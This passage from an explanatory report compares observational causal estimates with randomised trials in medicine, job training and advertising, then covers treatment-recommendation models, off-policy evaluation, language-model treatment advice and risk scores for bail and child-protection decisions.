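Adjustment helped, but not much. The 70% agreement is about the same as the 66% for RCT-DUPLICATE, although the correlation is far lower. Agreement is probably this high because the median cancer trial had only 396 patients, and small trials have wide confidence intervals that an estimate can easily fall inside. Even the unadjusted estimates did so more than half the time.

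The adjusted registry analysis mostly erred by finding significant differences in survival where the trials did not. It found one for 57 of the 92 trials that had found no significant difference. This is partly because of the registry's size, since a huge sample can make a trivial difference significant, but a huge sample also makes a biased estimate look precise.

The registry has no record of several things that oncologists consider when choosing a treatment, including how active the patient still is, whether they smoke and their blood test results, or of which chemotherapy drug was used. Kumar and colleagues also counted survival from the date of diagnosis, which can cause immortal time bias when one treatment takes longer than the other. They tested whether susceptibility to this bias, cancer type, treatment type or disease severity predicted which analyses would match their trials, and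 none did.

More careful observational designs have not clearly solved the problem of disagreement with trials in cancer research. *Target trial emulation in oncology*, a 2026 review, includes 21 emulations that researchers had compared with a trial. In 15 of them (71%), the estimate fell inside the trial's confidence interval, but only nine also agreed with the trial on statistical significance. Those nine had reproduced a median of 80% of the trial's eligibility criteria, compared with 52% for the rest.

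### The 2026 summary and its correction

The broadest summary so far is *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, published in the BMJ in May 2026. The reviewers searched for studies from 2010 to October 2025 that explicitly tried to copy a named trial, and found 49, with 106 pairs of results, nearly all about drugs. In July they published a correction because they had copied some intervals wrongly and taken some estimates for the wrong outcome. The correlation changed from 0.59 to 0.58, and the conclusions did not change. The table uses the corrected figures.

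| Comparison | Pairs | Correlation | Estimate inside the trial's interval | Gap within chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Schneeweiss, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| Close copies only | 16 | 0.93 | 88% | 88% |
| Kumar and colleagues, with regression | 141 | 0.26 | 70% | Not reported |
| *Concordance*, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% | 79% |
| Close copies only | 62 | 0.83 | 79% | 87% |

In the BMJ review, observational and trial estimates agreed within chance in 68% of the 44 pairs that were not close copies. The review therefore supports RCT-DUPLICATE's main finding that copying the trial design closely matters, although 29 of the pairs come from RCT-DUPLICATE itself.

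The review gives much less support to the explanation by Heyard and colleagues. Their strongest feature, making patients stop an earlier drug, had no association with agreement across the 106 pairs. The reviewers' final model used delayed effects, treatment begun in hospital and differences in the share of men and women, and it explained only about 10% of the variation. Some of the remainder is chance, but the list of features that matter isn't settled. Before the small July correction, treatment begun in hospital was significant on its own and delayed effects weren't, but the correction reversed this.

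### What a small average error can hide

The BMJ reviewers also divided each emulation's ratio by its trial's ratio. The average of this *ratio of ratios* was 0.97, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.03, so the emulations' estimates were not clearly too high or too low overall. This average is almost no help in judging whether to trust any particular study.

An average ratio of ratios near 1 can hide large errors in individual emulations. Suppose two trials both find a hazard ratio of 0.80, and their emulations give 0.56 and 1.14. The ratios of ratios are 0.70 and 1.43, which average to about 1 on the logarithmic scale. But the first emulation more than doubles the estimated benefit, and the second would lead doctors to withhold a drug that works.

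Errors did cancel in this way. Emulations gave ratios 24% lower than the trials for blood clots in the veins and 9% lower for major cardiovascular events, but 20% higher for respiratory outcomes. Emulations based on insurance claims gave ratios 11% lower, as did the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs, which make up a large part of this group. Of the 106 emulations, 63 came within 20% of the trial's estimate. Another 18 had larger errors than those in the example, with estimates less than 0.70 times or more than 1.43 times the trial's.

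The average gap in RCT-DUPLICATE was also practically zero, but the range expected to cover 95% of gaps ran from about a third below the trial's estimate to almost a half above it. If a trial found a hazard ratio of 0.80, the claims study could have found anything from roughly 0.55 to 1.18. Some of this spread comes from chance in the trials, so it overstates the emulations' errors. It is still a reason for caution before acting on a hazard ratio of 0.85 from claims data.

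### Which trials researchers choose to copy

The trials in these comparisons aren't a random sample of medical questions. RCT-DUPLICATE included only trials whose patients, treatments and outcomes could be identified in insurance claims, and dropped those for which matching failed to balance the important confounders. These exclusions were sensible, since a study that failed these checks would be unreliable, but they mean that the 75% figure describes agreement under favourable conditions.

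Most of their trials also compared one drug with another. When two drugs treat the same condition, doctors often have no strong reason to give sicker patients one or the other. Confounding is likely to be worse when the choice is whether to treat someone at all, as it is in many of the decisions in this report.

Almost all of the researchers also knew the trial's result before they started. An analyst whose estimate disagrees with the trial may look harder for mistakes than one whose estimate agrees, and may never publish the estimate. In the BMJ review, the minority of studies with a registered protocol agreed with their trials no more or less than the others did. That is mildly reassuring, but when a protocol is registered after the trial has reported, we still can't tell what the analyst would have done without knowing the result.

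The best evidence on this point comes from observational studies published before the trials they were compared with. The BMJ review cites Hemkens and colleagues, who found 16 such comparisons of death rates. The observational studies overestimated the benefits of treatment, with a ratio of ratios of 1.31 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.65). They did not explicitly emulate trials, and some probably had the design flaws that emulation is meant to prevent. So it isn't clear how much of the overestimate came from poor design and how much from the researchers not knowing the trial results.

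People mostly want emulations for questions that no trial has answered. Of the 541 papers that the BMJ reviewers excluded after reading them in full, 446 had emulated a purely hypothetical trial, so there were no trial results to show how often their estimates were right.

### Job training

Economists ran the classic comparison outside medicine decades earlier. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme offered up to a year of paid, supervised work experience to randomly chosen Americans with very poor job prospects, including former addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. In 1986, Robert LaLonde asked what economists would have concluded without the randomised control group. He replaced it with people from two national surveys and applied the standard methods of the time.

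*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes the study and reanalyses its data. In the experiment, the programme raised men's 1978 earnings by $886. Estimates that used men from the surveys as the comparison group varied widely, and many were large and negative. The groups were hardly comparable. Only 17% of the men in the programme were married, compared with 71% and 87% in the two surveys, and they had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for the men in the surveys.

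In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba used propensity scores on a subset of the men, whose 1974 earnings were also known, and came close to the experimental result. Imbens and Xu show why this result doesn't vindicate the newer methods, although many economists thought it did. For the same subset, the experiment found a gain of $1,794, while an unadjusted comparison with one of the surveys suggested a loss of $8,497. Nine methods that adjust for the men's characteristics all gave a gain, and several came close to the experimental figure. The methods agreed even better when Imbens and Xu first removed people who had no good match in the other group.

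With the other survey, the same trimming made the methods agree on a negative effect, but the experiment on the corresponding men showed a gain of $306 that could have been due to chance. Most of the modern estimates were also negative with LaLonde's original sample of men. The successful combination of subset and survey seems to have been an exception.

A negative control would have revealed the problem. The programme couldn't have changed earnings in 1975, before it started. Yet when Imbens and Xu used 1975 earnings as the outcome, every method found a large negative "effect" in the survey comparisons, including the comparison that had given the right answer for 1978. Negative controls did better here than in RCT-DUPLICATE, perhaps because earnings in an earlier year share nearly all the confounders of earnings in a later one. Imbens and Xu also describe a study of lottery players that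 passed the same kind of test, helped by six years of earnings records from before the win.

### Advertising

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) had much better data than LaLonde. They used 663 randomised experiments run on Facebook in 2019 and 2020, with a median of about 7.3 million users per experiment. For the observational version, they ignored the control group and compared users who saw an advertisement with eligible users who did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 user features, using neural networks for the propensity and outcome models.

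The table shows the median *lift*, the increase the advertisement caused in the number of people taking an action, as a percentage of those who would have taken it anyway.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Last step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

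For every 1,000 people who would have bought a product without the advertisement, the experimental estimate is 50 extra buyers, and the estimate from the better of the two methods is 240. Many experiments measured several actions, which gave 1,673 comparisons. Estimates from double machine learning differed significantly from the experimental results in 75% of these comparisons, and estimates from matching did in 89%.

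Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show somebody an advertisement, and the outcome depends partly on its prediction of whether that person will respond. It doesn't keep a full record of what went into each auction, so researchers can't reconstruct why one user saw the advertisement and a similar one didn't, even with thousands of features. The estimates were somewhat better for campaigns aimed at a broad audience and for those with many unexposed users to compare against.

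None of the comparisons in this section tests an estimate of the effect of a judge detaining someone or a lender approving a loan. The job-training programme is the closest to the courts, and its effect on former offenders was small and highly variable. For both decisions, the advertising results are probably a better guide than the drug trials. Facebook shows advertisements to people it expects to respond, just as judges release people they expect to behave and lenders approve people they expect to repay. Doctors choosing between two similar drugs have less reason to sort patients by their likely outcome. A lender that stores every input to its decisions has an advantage over Gordon and colleagues, who lacked a complete record of Facebook's auctions, but the record is also incomplete when a loan officer's impressions affect the decision.

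### Average effects and individual effects

Nearly all of this evidence concerns average effects. Each medical comparison is between one hazard ratio from the records and one from the trial. A model that helps to choose treatments has to predict which patients benefit more, and it can get this wrong even when its estimate of the average effect is right.

In the example of the two hundred patients, the drug lowers the risk of death by 15 percentage points for severe patients and five for mild ones. Suppose unrecorded confounders led an analyst to estimate the reverse, five points for severe patients and 15 for mild ones. The average would still be ten points, so it would match the average from a trial perfectly. But if the side effects were as bad as an eight-point increase in the risk of death, a hospital relying on the analyst's estimates would treat only the mild patients. With side effects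 included, this would be equivalent to causing three extra deaths, while treating only the severe patients would be equivalent to preventing seven.

Imbens and Xu tested whether observational data can also reproduce the effects for individual participants, which the medical studies do not test. They used causal forests to estimate the effect of job training for each participant, given his recorded characteristics, once from the experiment and once from the survey comparison that had estimated the average effect correctly.

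| | Range of effects from the experiment | Range of effects from the survey comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | −$236 to $3,817 | −$5,667 to $7,102 |
| After removing people without a good match | −$218 to $4,324 | −$2,877 to $5,758 |

Before trimming, the survey comparison suggested that the programme had lowered the earnings of more than a quarter of participants, some by thousands of dollars. In the experiment, hardly anyone lost much. A caseworker using these survey estimates to choose participants would have turned away many people the programme helped. After trimming, the survey and experimental estimates roughly agreed, though the survey estimates were still more spread out. They agreed less well with the other survey and with LaLonde's original sample.

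The experiment had fewer than 500 men in this subset, so its estimates for individuals are uncertain and make an imperfect standard. A trial large enough to estimate an average effect well is usually too small to estimate the effect well for each kind of patient, which is one reason researchers seldom make this comparison. The previous section's check of predicted against observed benefit has the same drawback, but it tests what a hospital would use the model for.

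## Choosing treatments in hospitals

A developer can avoid confounding by training a model on data from a randomised trial instead of ordinary records. Random assignment sets each patient's propensity score, so unrecorded frailty can't distort the comparison. But most trials are too small to show which patients benefit more than others.

### Oxygen targets learned from a trial

Hospital staff adjust the oxygen that a ventilator delivers to keep the patient's blood oxygen saturation near a target. Too little oxygen damages the organs, and too much may damage them as well. Several randomised trials compared lower targets with higher ones and found similar outcomes on average. That could mean the target doesn't matter, or that a lower target saves some patients and kills about as many others.

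Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*, used two trials to estimate how the effect of oxygen targets varies between patients. They trained their model on 1,682 patients from PILOT, a trial at one American hospital, who had oxygen saturation targets of either 90% or 98%. The inputs were information known at enrolment, such as age, diagnosis, heart rate and blood pressure. They compared six algorithms by cross-validation within PILOT and applied the best one, a version of the R-learner, to the 965 patients of ICU-ROX, an earlier trial in 21 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand.

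For these patients, the predicted effect of a lower target ranged from a 27-percentage-point fall in the risk of death within 28 days to a 34-point rise. To check these predictions, the researchers split the patients into thirds by predicted effect and compared the trial's two arms within each third.

| Third of patients | Deaths with lower target | Deaths with higher target | Effect of lower target, in points (95% interval) |
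|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to do better with a lower target | 32.7% | 38.9% | −6.1 (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Predicted to do about equally well | 28.7% | 28.5% | 0.2 (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Predicted to do better with a higher target | 32.9% | 19.9% | 13.0 (3.5 to 22.6) |

The observed effects follow the predicted order. If the target had the same effect on everyone, chance would produce differences this large between the thirds about one time in fifty. Most of the evidence comes from the bottom row, where patients were younger and more often had sepsis and a fast heart rate. The interval in the top row includes zero.

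The model is much weaker at ranking individuals. The *C-for-benefit* measures this ranking by pairing patients from the two arms who have similar predicted effects and treating the difference between their outcomes as the pair's observed benefit. The score is the chance that, of two pairs with different observed benefits, the pair with the larger observed benefit also had the larger predicted benefit. The model scored 0.55 (interval 0.50 to 0.60), compared with 0.5 for guessing.

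Buell and colleagues calculated that mortality would have been 6.4 percentage points lower if every ICU-ROX patient had received the target with the better predicted outcome instead of the randomly assigned one. Their death rates seem to support only about half of that reduction. The differences between the arms in the three thirds average 6.4 points, but this average compares patients who got the target with the better predicted outcome with patients who got the other one. Randomization had already given about half of the patients the target with the better predicted outcome. If death rates had been 32.7% in the top row, 28.6% in the middle and 19.9% in the bottom row, about 261 patients would have died instead of 291, a fall of three points.

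A three-point reduction in mortality would still save many lives. UChicago Medicine's *Personalized oxygenation could improve outcomes for patients on ventilators* quotes an editorial by Derek Angus, a critical care specialist, who called the consequences "staggering" if the results were true and generalisable. There are reasons to doubt that they are. When Buell and colleagues reversed the order, training on ICU-ROX and testing on PILOT, the model performed worse, which they attributed to the smaller training sample.

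Other attempts to learn individual effects from trials have often failed. Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, applied 17 methods, including the S-, T-, X- and DR-learners and causal forests, to two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with about 40,000 patients in total. Most of the methods estimated that aspirin helped some patients and not others, but none gave consistently reliable predictions, even for held-out patients from the same trial. Aspirin prevented only about ten deaths or further strokes per 1,000 patients, so its effect may have varied little between patients, in which case the variation that the methods estimated was mostly noise. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a scoping review, describes two reports that applied causal forests to the same pair of blood pressure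 trials. One found that the effect varied between patients and the other did not. In another report, changing an algorithm's random seed changed the answer.

A randomised trial of the oxygen model itself, called EXPRESS, began in May 2026. Tundra Space's *Examination of Personalized SpO2 Targets*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the plan. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville has built the model into its electronic records and will enrol 3,000 patients. Staff will use the target the model predicts is best for each patient in one group, and will choose a target without seeing the prediction in the other. The main outcome is death in hospital within 28 days. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on this outcome in December 2029, according to an earlier version of the entry on Syfrah (2026).

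If usual care does about as well as random assignment did, a trial of this size would have only an even chance of a statistically significant result if mortality fell by three percentage points, but would almost certainly get one if it fell by 6.4 points. The 6.4-point figure also appears in the grant abstract, reproduced in OpenGrants' *Personalized oxygen therapy for critically ill adults*. The abstract's second aim is to test whether patients with a larger predicted benefit gain more. That would show whether the model's predictions about individuals are right, which a difference in average mortality alone would not.

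One part of the pattern has since lost support. Among the ICU-ROX patients predicted to do better with a lower oxygen target, 26% had a brain injury from lack of oxygen, compared with 11% of those predicted to do better with a higher one. Such injuries often follow a cardiac arrest. The LOGICAL trial compared lower with higher oxygen exposure in 1,840 unconscious patients after cardiac arrest. *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest*, an announcement by the Medical Research Institute of New Zealand (MRINZ), reports that 38.2% of the patients given less oxygen and 39.7% of those given more survived with a good functional outcome. LOGICAL didn't test the model, which combines many characteristics, but its result counts against the simplest explanation of the pattern, that patients with these brain injuries benefit from less oxygen. MRINZ also leads Mega-ROX,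 a trial of oxygen strategies that has enrolled 40,000 ventilated patients. Researchers could use its data to test the model on a sample about forty times the size of ICU-ROX.

### Treatments that change from hour to hour

An oxygen target is roughly a single choice, but doctors treating sepsis adjust fluids and drugs every hour or so, and each decision changes the condition on which the next one depends. Suppose a drug given at ten o'clock raises a patient's blood pressure, and the doctor checks the pressure at eleven to decide whether to continue. The eleven o'clock reading is both a confounder for the second decision and a mediator of the first. Simply adjusting for it hides part of the first dose's effect, while ignoring it leaves the estimated effect of the second dose confounded. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this treatment-confounder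 feedback.

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding good rules for a series of decisions. A common version assigns a value to every action in every situation:

value of an action now = immediate reward + γ × value of the best action at the next step

The reward might be positive when the patient's blood pressure recovers and strongly negative when the patient dies. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A program can learn chess by trying out moves, but a hospital can't let a program try out drugs on patients, so the program has to learn these values from what doctors did in the past.

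The best-known early example was the AI Clinician of 2018, which learned from intensive-care records to recommend how much fluid and blood-pressure-raising medication to give patients with sepsis. Its developers reported that deaths were least common among patients whose doses had been close to the recommended ones. Critics found this unconvincing because doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, many of whom die, so almost any rule that recommends moderate doses would seem to save lives on this test. According to Feng and colleagues, these sepsis studies and their critics showed that a model can predict well and still recommend unsafe treatment.

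### Evaluating a rule that nobody has followed

Estimating how patients would fare under a new rule from records of decisions made under another one is called *off-policy evaluation*. The main tool is the *importance weight*. For a single decision, it is

weight = (chance that the new rule takes the recorded action) / (chance that the doctors took it)

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, applies inverse propensity weighting to a treatment rule. The paper shows that the average of weight × outcome over the old records equals the expected outcome under the new rule if the records contain every confounder.

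The rule "treat severe cases and nobody else" matches what doctors did for 160 of the 200 invented patients, the 80 severe ones they treated and the 80 mild ones they didn't. Doctors treated 80% of severe patients and left 80% of mild ones untreated, so each of the 160 gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The other 40 get a weight of zero. The 160 had 36 + 8 = 44 deaths, which count as 44 × 1.25 = 55 after weighting, the same number we got from the death rates directly.

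For a series of decisions, the analyst multiplies together the weights from all the steps. If doctors agree with the new rule half the time at each of ten steps, only one record in 1,024 (2¹⁰) agrees with it throughout, and that record gets a weight of 1,024. A hospital with 10,240 patients would judge the rule on about ten of them. If four of the ten died, the estimated death rate would be 40%, and one more death would make it 50%.

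Real doctors and rules may agree more often than that, but a patient's stay can also include many more decisions. With hourly decisions over five days and 95% agreement each hour, about one record in 470 would match the rule at every decision.

Errors in the estimated probabilities multiply too. If the analyst overestimates the probability of each of a doctor's ten recorded choices by 10%, the final weight is too small by a factor of about 2.6. The weights are also right only if there is no unmeasured confounding at any step. Feng and colleagues list ways this assumption can fail, such as doctors acting on an informal impression of frailty or on a family's unrecorded wishes.

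*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. If twelve patients happened to match instead of ten and all of them died, the plain formula would give a death rate of 120%. The weighted estimate avoids this but still comes from only those twelve patients.

### When to start vasopressin

Doctors treating septic shock first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and may add a second drug, vasopressin. No randomised trial has established when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning model on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Every hour for up to five days, the model chose whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and the norepinephrine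 dose.

The researchers tested the resulting rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, while doctors had done so in 31%, and it would have started it when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. Estimated by weighted importance sampling, the rule's average reward was 31 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions (interval 15 to 52), though a reward point has no direct clinical meaning. In the smaller group of patients held out from the California hospitals, the interval for this difference was −48 to 129, which includes zero.

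In a second analysis, patients had lower odds of dying when the doctor's action in a given hour matched the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91). Comparing single hours uses far more of the data than matching whole stays would, but it doesn't estimate what would happen if doctors followed the rule throughout a stay. Few doctors came close to doing so. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it, only 338 (14%) got it in the recommended hour.

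The result is also fragile. Its E-value is 1.46, compared with 2.15 for our invented drug, and would be about 1.27 for the end of the interval closest to no effect. The records lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it, either of which could plausibly matter that much. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted every part of the reward equally, or lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95. The change to γ is drastic, since a death 120 hours ahead then counts for 0.2% of an immediate one instead of 30%. But nobody knows the right step length or reward weights, so a rule that works should hold up under reasonable changes to them.

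One of the negative controls was whether patients died in an odd-numbered or even-numbered hour. As expected, following the rule had no clear effect on this. But the sickest patients are no more likely to die in odd hours than in even ones, so the check would have shown no clear effect even if severity had badly confounded the main result.

The kidney results are a more useful warning. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had about half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47). The Bottom Line's *OVISS* reports that in earlier randomised trials, vasopressin did not significantly lower mortality and did little for kidney function. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that earlier treatment might work better than the treatment in those trials, but an effect this large seems more likely to reflect differences between the patients.

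The rule has not been tested prospectively. Kalimouttou and colleagues say that bedside use requires randomised trials, and HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. Because the rule starts vasopressin within a few hours for nearly all patients, a trial that gave it early to everyone would test most of what the rule recommends, without any model. Researchers would then have to test whether using the model to identify the other 13% adds any benefit.

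### Doses and side effects

Researchers have also applied the methods to single treatment decisions, using ordinary hospital records. Secukinumab is a drug for psoriatic arthritis, an inflammation of the joints that affects people with psoriasis. Kiltz, Glassen and colleagues (2026), in *Using causal machine learning and real world data*, compared starting doses of 150 mg and 300 mg in 1,235 German patients. On a scale from 0 to 10, symptoms improved by 0.37 points more on the higher dose, or 0.24 points more after adjustment. This gain is small, since the study defined effective treatment as an improvement of at least three points.

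The estimated effect was larger for patients with a body mass index above 32.5 (0.52 points) than for the rest (0.14). The model's recommendations depend almost entirely on how much improvement is taken to justify the extra cost and possible side effects, which the model does not include.

| Smallest gain that justifies the higher dose | Share of patients who would start on it |
|---|---|
| None required | 98% |
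| 0.2 points | 66% |
| 0.5 points | 9% |

Some of the researchers work for Novartis, which makes the drug. They call the analysis exploratory and report no change in care.

Radiotherapy for head and neck cancer can kill part of the jawbone, sometimes years later. *Causal machine learning for extracting insights from observational radiotherapy data* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that used causal forests on 931 patients to estimate how much a higher dose raises this risk. The effect seemed largest for patients aged 50 to 60. The data didn't include bone density, nutrition or genetic susceptibility. Sui and colleagues don't report that any clinic has changed its doses, but they see such results as a way to choose patients for trials of lower doses. This is sensible because, if the age pattern is wrong, the trial will be less efficient but will still compare the doses fairly.

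A model may also perform worse at another hospital. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* describes a model for choosing between two ways of supporting a patient's breathing without a tube in the windpipe. Its AUC for predicting who would later need the tube was 0.82 at one site and 0.63 at a second. Retraining on a quarter of the second site's patients raised it to 0.73. The researchers nevertheless classed a patient as better off with one method if the predicted risks differed by more than 0.1 percentage points, a margin far smaller than the model's likely errors. They tested the model only on past patients.

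### Language models that advise on treatment

Doctors and patients now also ask chatbots about treatments. Developers train the language models behind these chatbots first to continue human text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Weisenthal argues that neither kind of training identifies which treatment works.

Suppose a hospital trained a language model on the notes of the two hundred patients to write the treatment plans a doctor would have written. It would recommend the drug for 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. In the second version of the invented records, the drug raised the death rate in both groups, but doctors gave it to the same patients. A model trained on those notes would learn the same plans and recommend the harmful drug just as often.

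Training a model on people's ratings of its answers adds information about whether readers are satisfied, not about patients' health. In Weisenthal's example, people who prefer natural remedies rate the answers, and the model then favours diet and exercise over statins, even though the chance that a statin prevents a heart attack hasn't changed.

Developers could instead train on what happened to the patients afterwards, perhaps extracting it from follow-up notes. Weisenthal sets out an objective of the form

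expected benefit to patients − λ × distance from what doctors usually do

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to ordinary practice. But estimating the expected benefit from old notes again requires importance weights, or something equivalent, and the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. Notes may help a little here, since a doctor who never fills in a field for frailty may still write that a patient came in leaning on a daughter's arm. Companies can also improve a chatbot by trying different answers on users and seeing which they prefer. They can't hand out statins at random to see who has a heart attack, except in a trial.

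Many treatment questions don't need a causal model, because trials have already answered them and a language model can find the guideline. Weisenthal accepts that this is useful but compares it to asking a chatbot to guess the average blood pressure of the people in a room when one could measure it. That seems too harsh for statins, because trials have measured their effects and doctors rely on the same publications. It is fair for the timing of vasopressin, since no trial has settled that question and a chatbot's answer reflects practice and opinion.

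Diagnosis is different because it is largely a prediction task. The patient already has the disease, whatever the doctor does next, and later tests can often show which disease it was. Developers can therefore score a system against known answers, and systems such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO have scored highly. Treatment decisions have no such known answers. A benchmark that compares a model's advice with what doctors did, or with what a panel of experts would do, measures agreement with doctors, so a model would lose points when it was right and the doctors were wrong.

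## Bail and child-protection decisions

Shortly after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home until the case ends, and on what conditions. The judge can accept a promise to come back, demand a cash deposit (bail), or keep the person in jail. Judges ordinarily consider the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). New York's law focuses on the risk of missing a court date.

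The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk assessment, gives a defendant separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and of new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Court staff calculate these by adding up points for the person's age and criminal history. Under the scoring table in Imai's 2025 slides, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a 21-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one recently missed court date gets four points for missing court, which convert to a score of 4, and seven points for new crime, which convert to a 5. Race, gender, jobs and family ties don't count. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation.

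According to the slides, the PSA is used in more than 25 states. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) reports that dozens of jurisdictions give it to judges.

These scores are meant to predict how a person would behave if released, so their developers face the problem of selective labels. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Sixty have relatives in the courtroom, and 10% of these would be arrested again if released. The other 40 came alone, and 50% of these would be arrested again. A judge who notices the relatives releases the 60 and jails the 40. The rearrest rate in the data for people with this criminal history is then 10%, but if the court released all 100, 26 would be arrested again. Adding more cases from the same judge wouldn't help, because the judge would still jail the defendants who came alone, so the data would still lack outcomes for them.

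### Lenient and strict judges

Judges differ in how often they release defendants, and many courts assign cases to judges by rota. Which judge a defendant gets is therefore close to random, so researchers can use the assignment as a natural experiment.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 cases by rota. The lenient judge releases 80 defendants, of whom 16 miss court, and the strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 miss court. To test a predictive model, we use it to pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 80 released defendants, and suppose 9 of those 20 missed court. If the lenient judge had jailed them too, 60 defendants would have been released and 7 would have missed court, so the model would have chosen better than the strict judge at the same jailing rate. The test doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because all 80 were released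 and the court recorded whether they appeared.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this design on arrests in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Their best-known result comes from a simulation that replaced the judges' decisions with a model's ranking. Using the ranking could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly means missed court dates, in line with New York's law.

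The comparison of lenient and strict judges supports only part of this. It shows how well a model would choose additional people to jail, but a model that replaces judges would also release some people whom even lenient judges jailed. The researchers had to assume that those people would behave much like released defendants with the same records, an assumption that fails for the 40 defendants who came to court alone. The simulation also assumes that courts would follow the ranking. And a judge may consider more than the predicted outcome, such as a victim's safety, though Kleinberg and colleagues found that the gains held for violent crime too.

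The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk of misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

The same design can estimate what detention does to people. Suppose that two years later 30 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants have a new arrest, and 34 of the strict judge's. The strict judge jailed 20 more people, so if jailing them caused the four extra arrests, detention raised their chance of a new arrest by

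(34% − 30%) / (40% − 20%) = 20 percentage points.

Statisticians call the judge an *instrumental variable* here. The calculation doesn't require the records to contain every confounder, but it does rest on three assumptions. The rota must be arbitrary. The judge must affect later arrests only through detention, which would be false if the strict judge also imposed drug tests on everybody released. And the lenient judge must be willing to release anyone the strict judge would release. If the strict judge were unusually easy on drunk drivers, the 20 points would mix the effects of jailing some people with the effects of releasing others. Even when all three assumptions hold, the estimate covers only people whose detention depended on which judge they got, not people whom every judge would jail.

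Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) applied this method to real bail judges in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*. Detention made defendants more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty, and less likely to have a formal job afterwards. It had no net effect on future crime.

### Which calls to investigate

Child-protection agencies have a similar problem. American agencies receive more than 4.1 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and a call worker decides whether to investigate each one. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of model that help with this decision. The *observational* model predicts whether somebody will report the family again given what the agency usually does, which is the risk under current care defined earlier.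 The *counterfactual* model predicts whether somebody will report the family again if the agency doesn't investigate, which is the risk under no action.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two can differ. A county receives 200 calls, half of them about families with earlier reports. Without an investigation, 50% of the families with earlier reports and 20% of the others would be reported again within six months. An investigation lowers the rate to 10% for both groups. Call workers investigate 80 of the 100 families with earlier reports and 20 of the others.

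| | Families with earlier reports | Other families |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated, then reported again | 8 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Not investigated, then reported again | 10 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Observational model's prediction | 18% | 18% |
| Counterfactual model's prediction | 50% | 20% |

The observational model gives both kinds of family the same rating because investigations have hidden the difference between them. A county that relied on the model would have no reason to investigate the first kind more often than the second.

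A standard test would nevertheless favour the observational model, because it correctly predicts the 36 new reports that occurred, while the counterfactual model predicts 70. Testing only on the 100 families that nobody investigated is better but still misleading. The observational model predicts 18 new reports among them and there were 26, so it seems to be 8 percentage points too low. If the county had investigated nobody, 70 of the 200 families, or 35%, would have been reported again, so the model's overall prediction of 18% is 17 points too low. The error looks smaller among the uninvestigated families because they are mostly the safer ones.

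Coston and colleagues instead use the doubly robust formula described earlier to estimate what would have happened to every family without an investigation. In the example, each uninvestigated family with earlier reports represents five such families, and each of the other uninvestigated families represents 1.25. The 10 new reports in the first group then count as 50 and the 16 in the second count as 20, which gives the correct 35%.

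They first tried this on 100,000 artificial cases for which they knew both potential outcomes. The wrong model did better on the standard test, while the doubly robust test gave results closest to the truth. They then used records of more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with over 1,000 variables per call. The observational model again did better on the standard test, and the two models did about equally well on the test that used uninvestigated calls. On the doubly robust test, the counterfactual model did better in both ranking accuracy and calibration.

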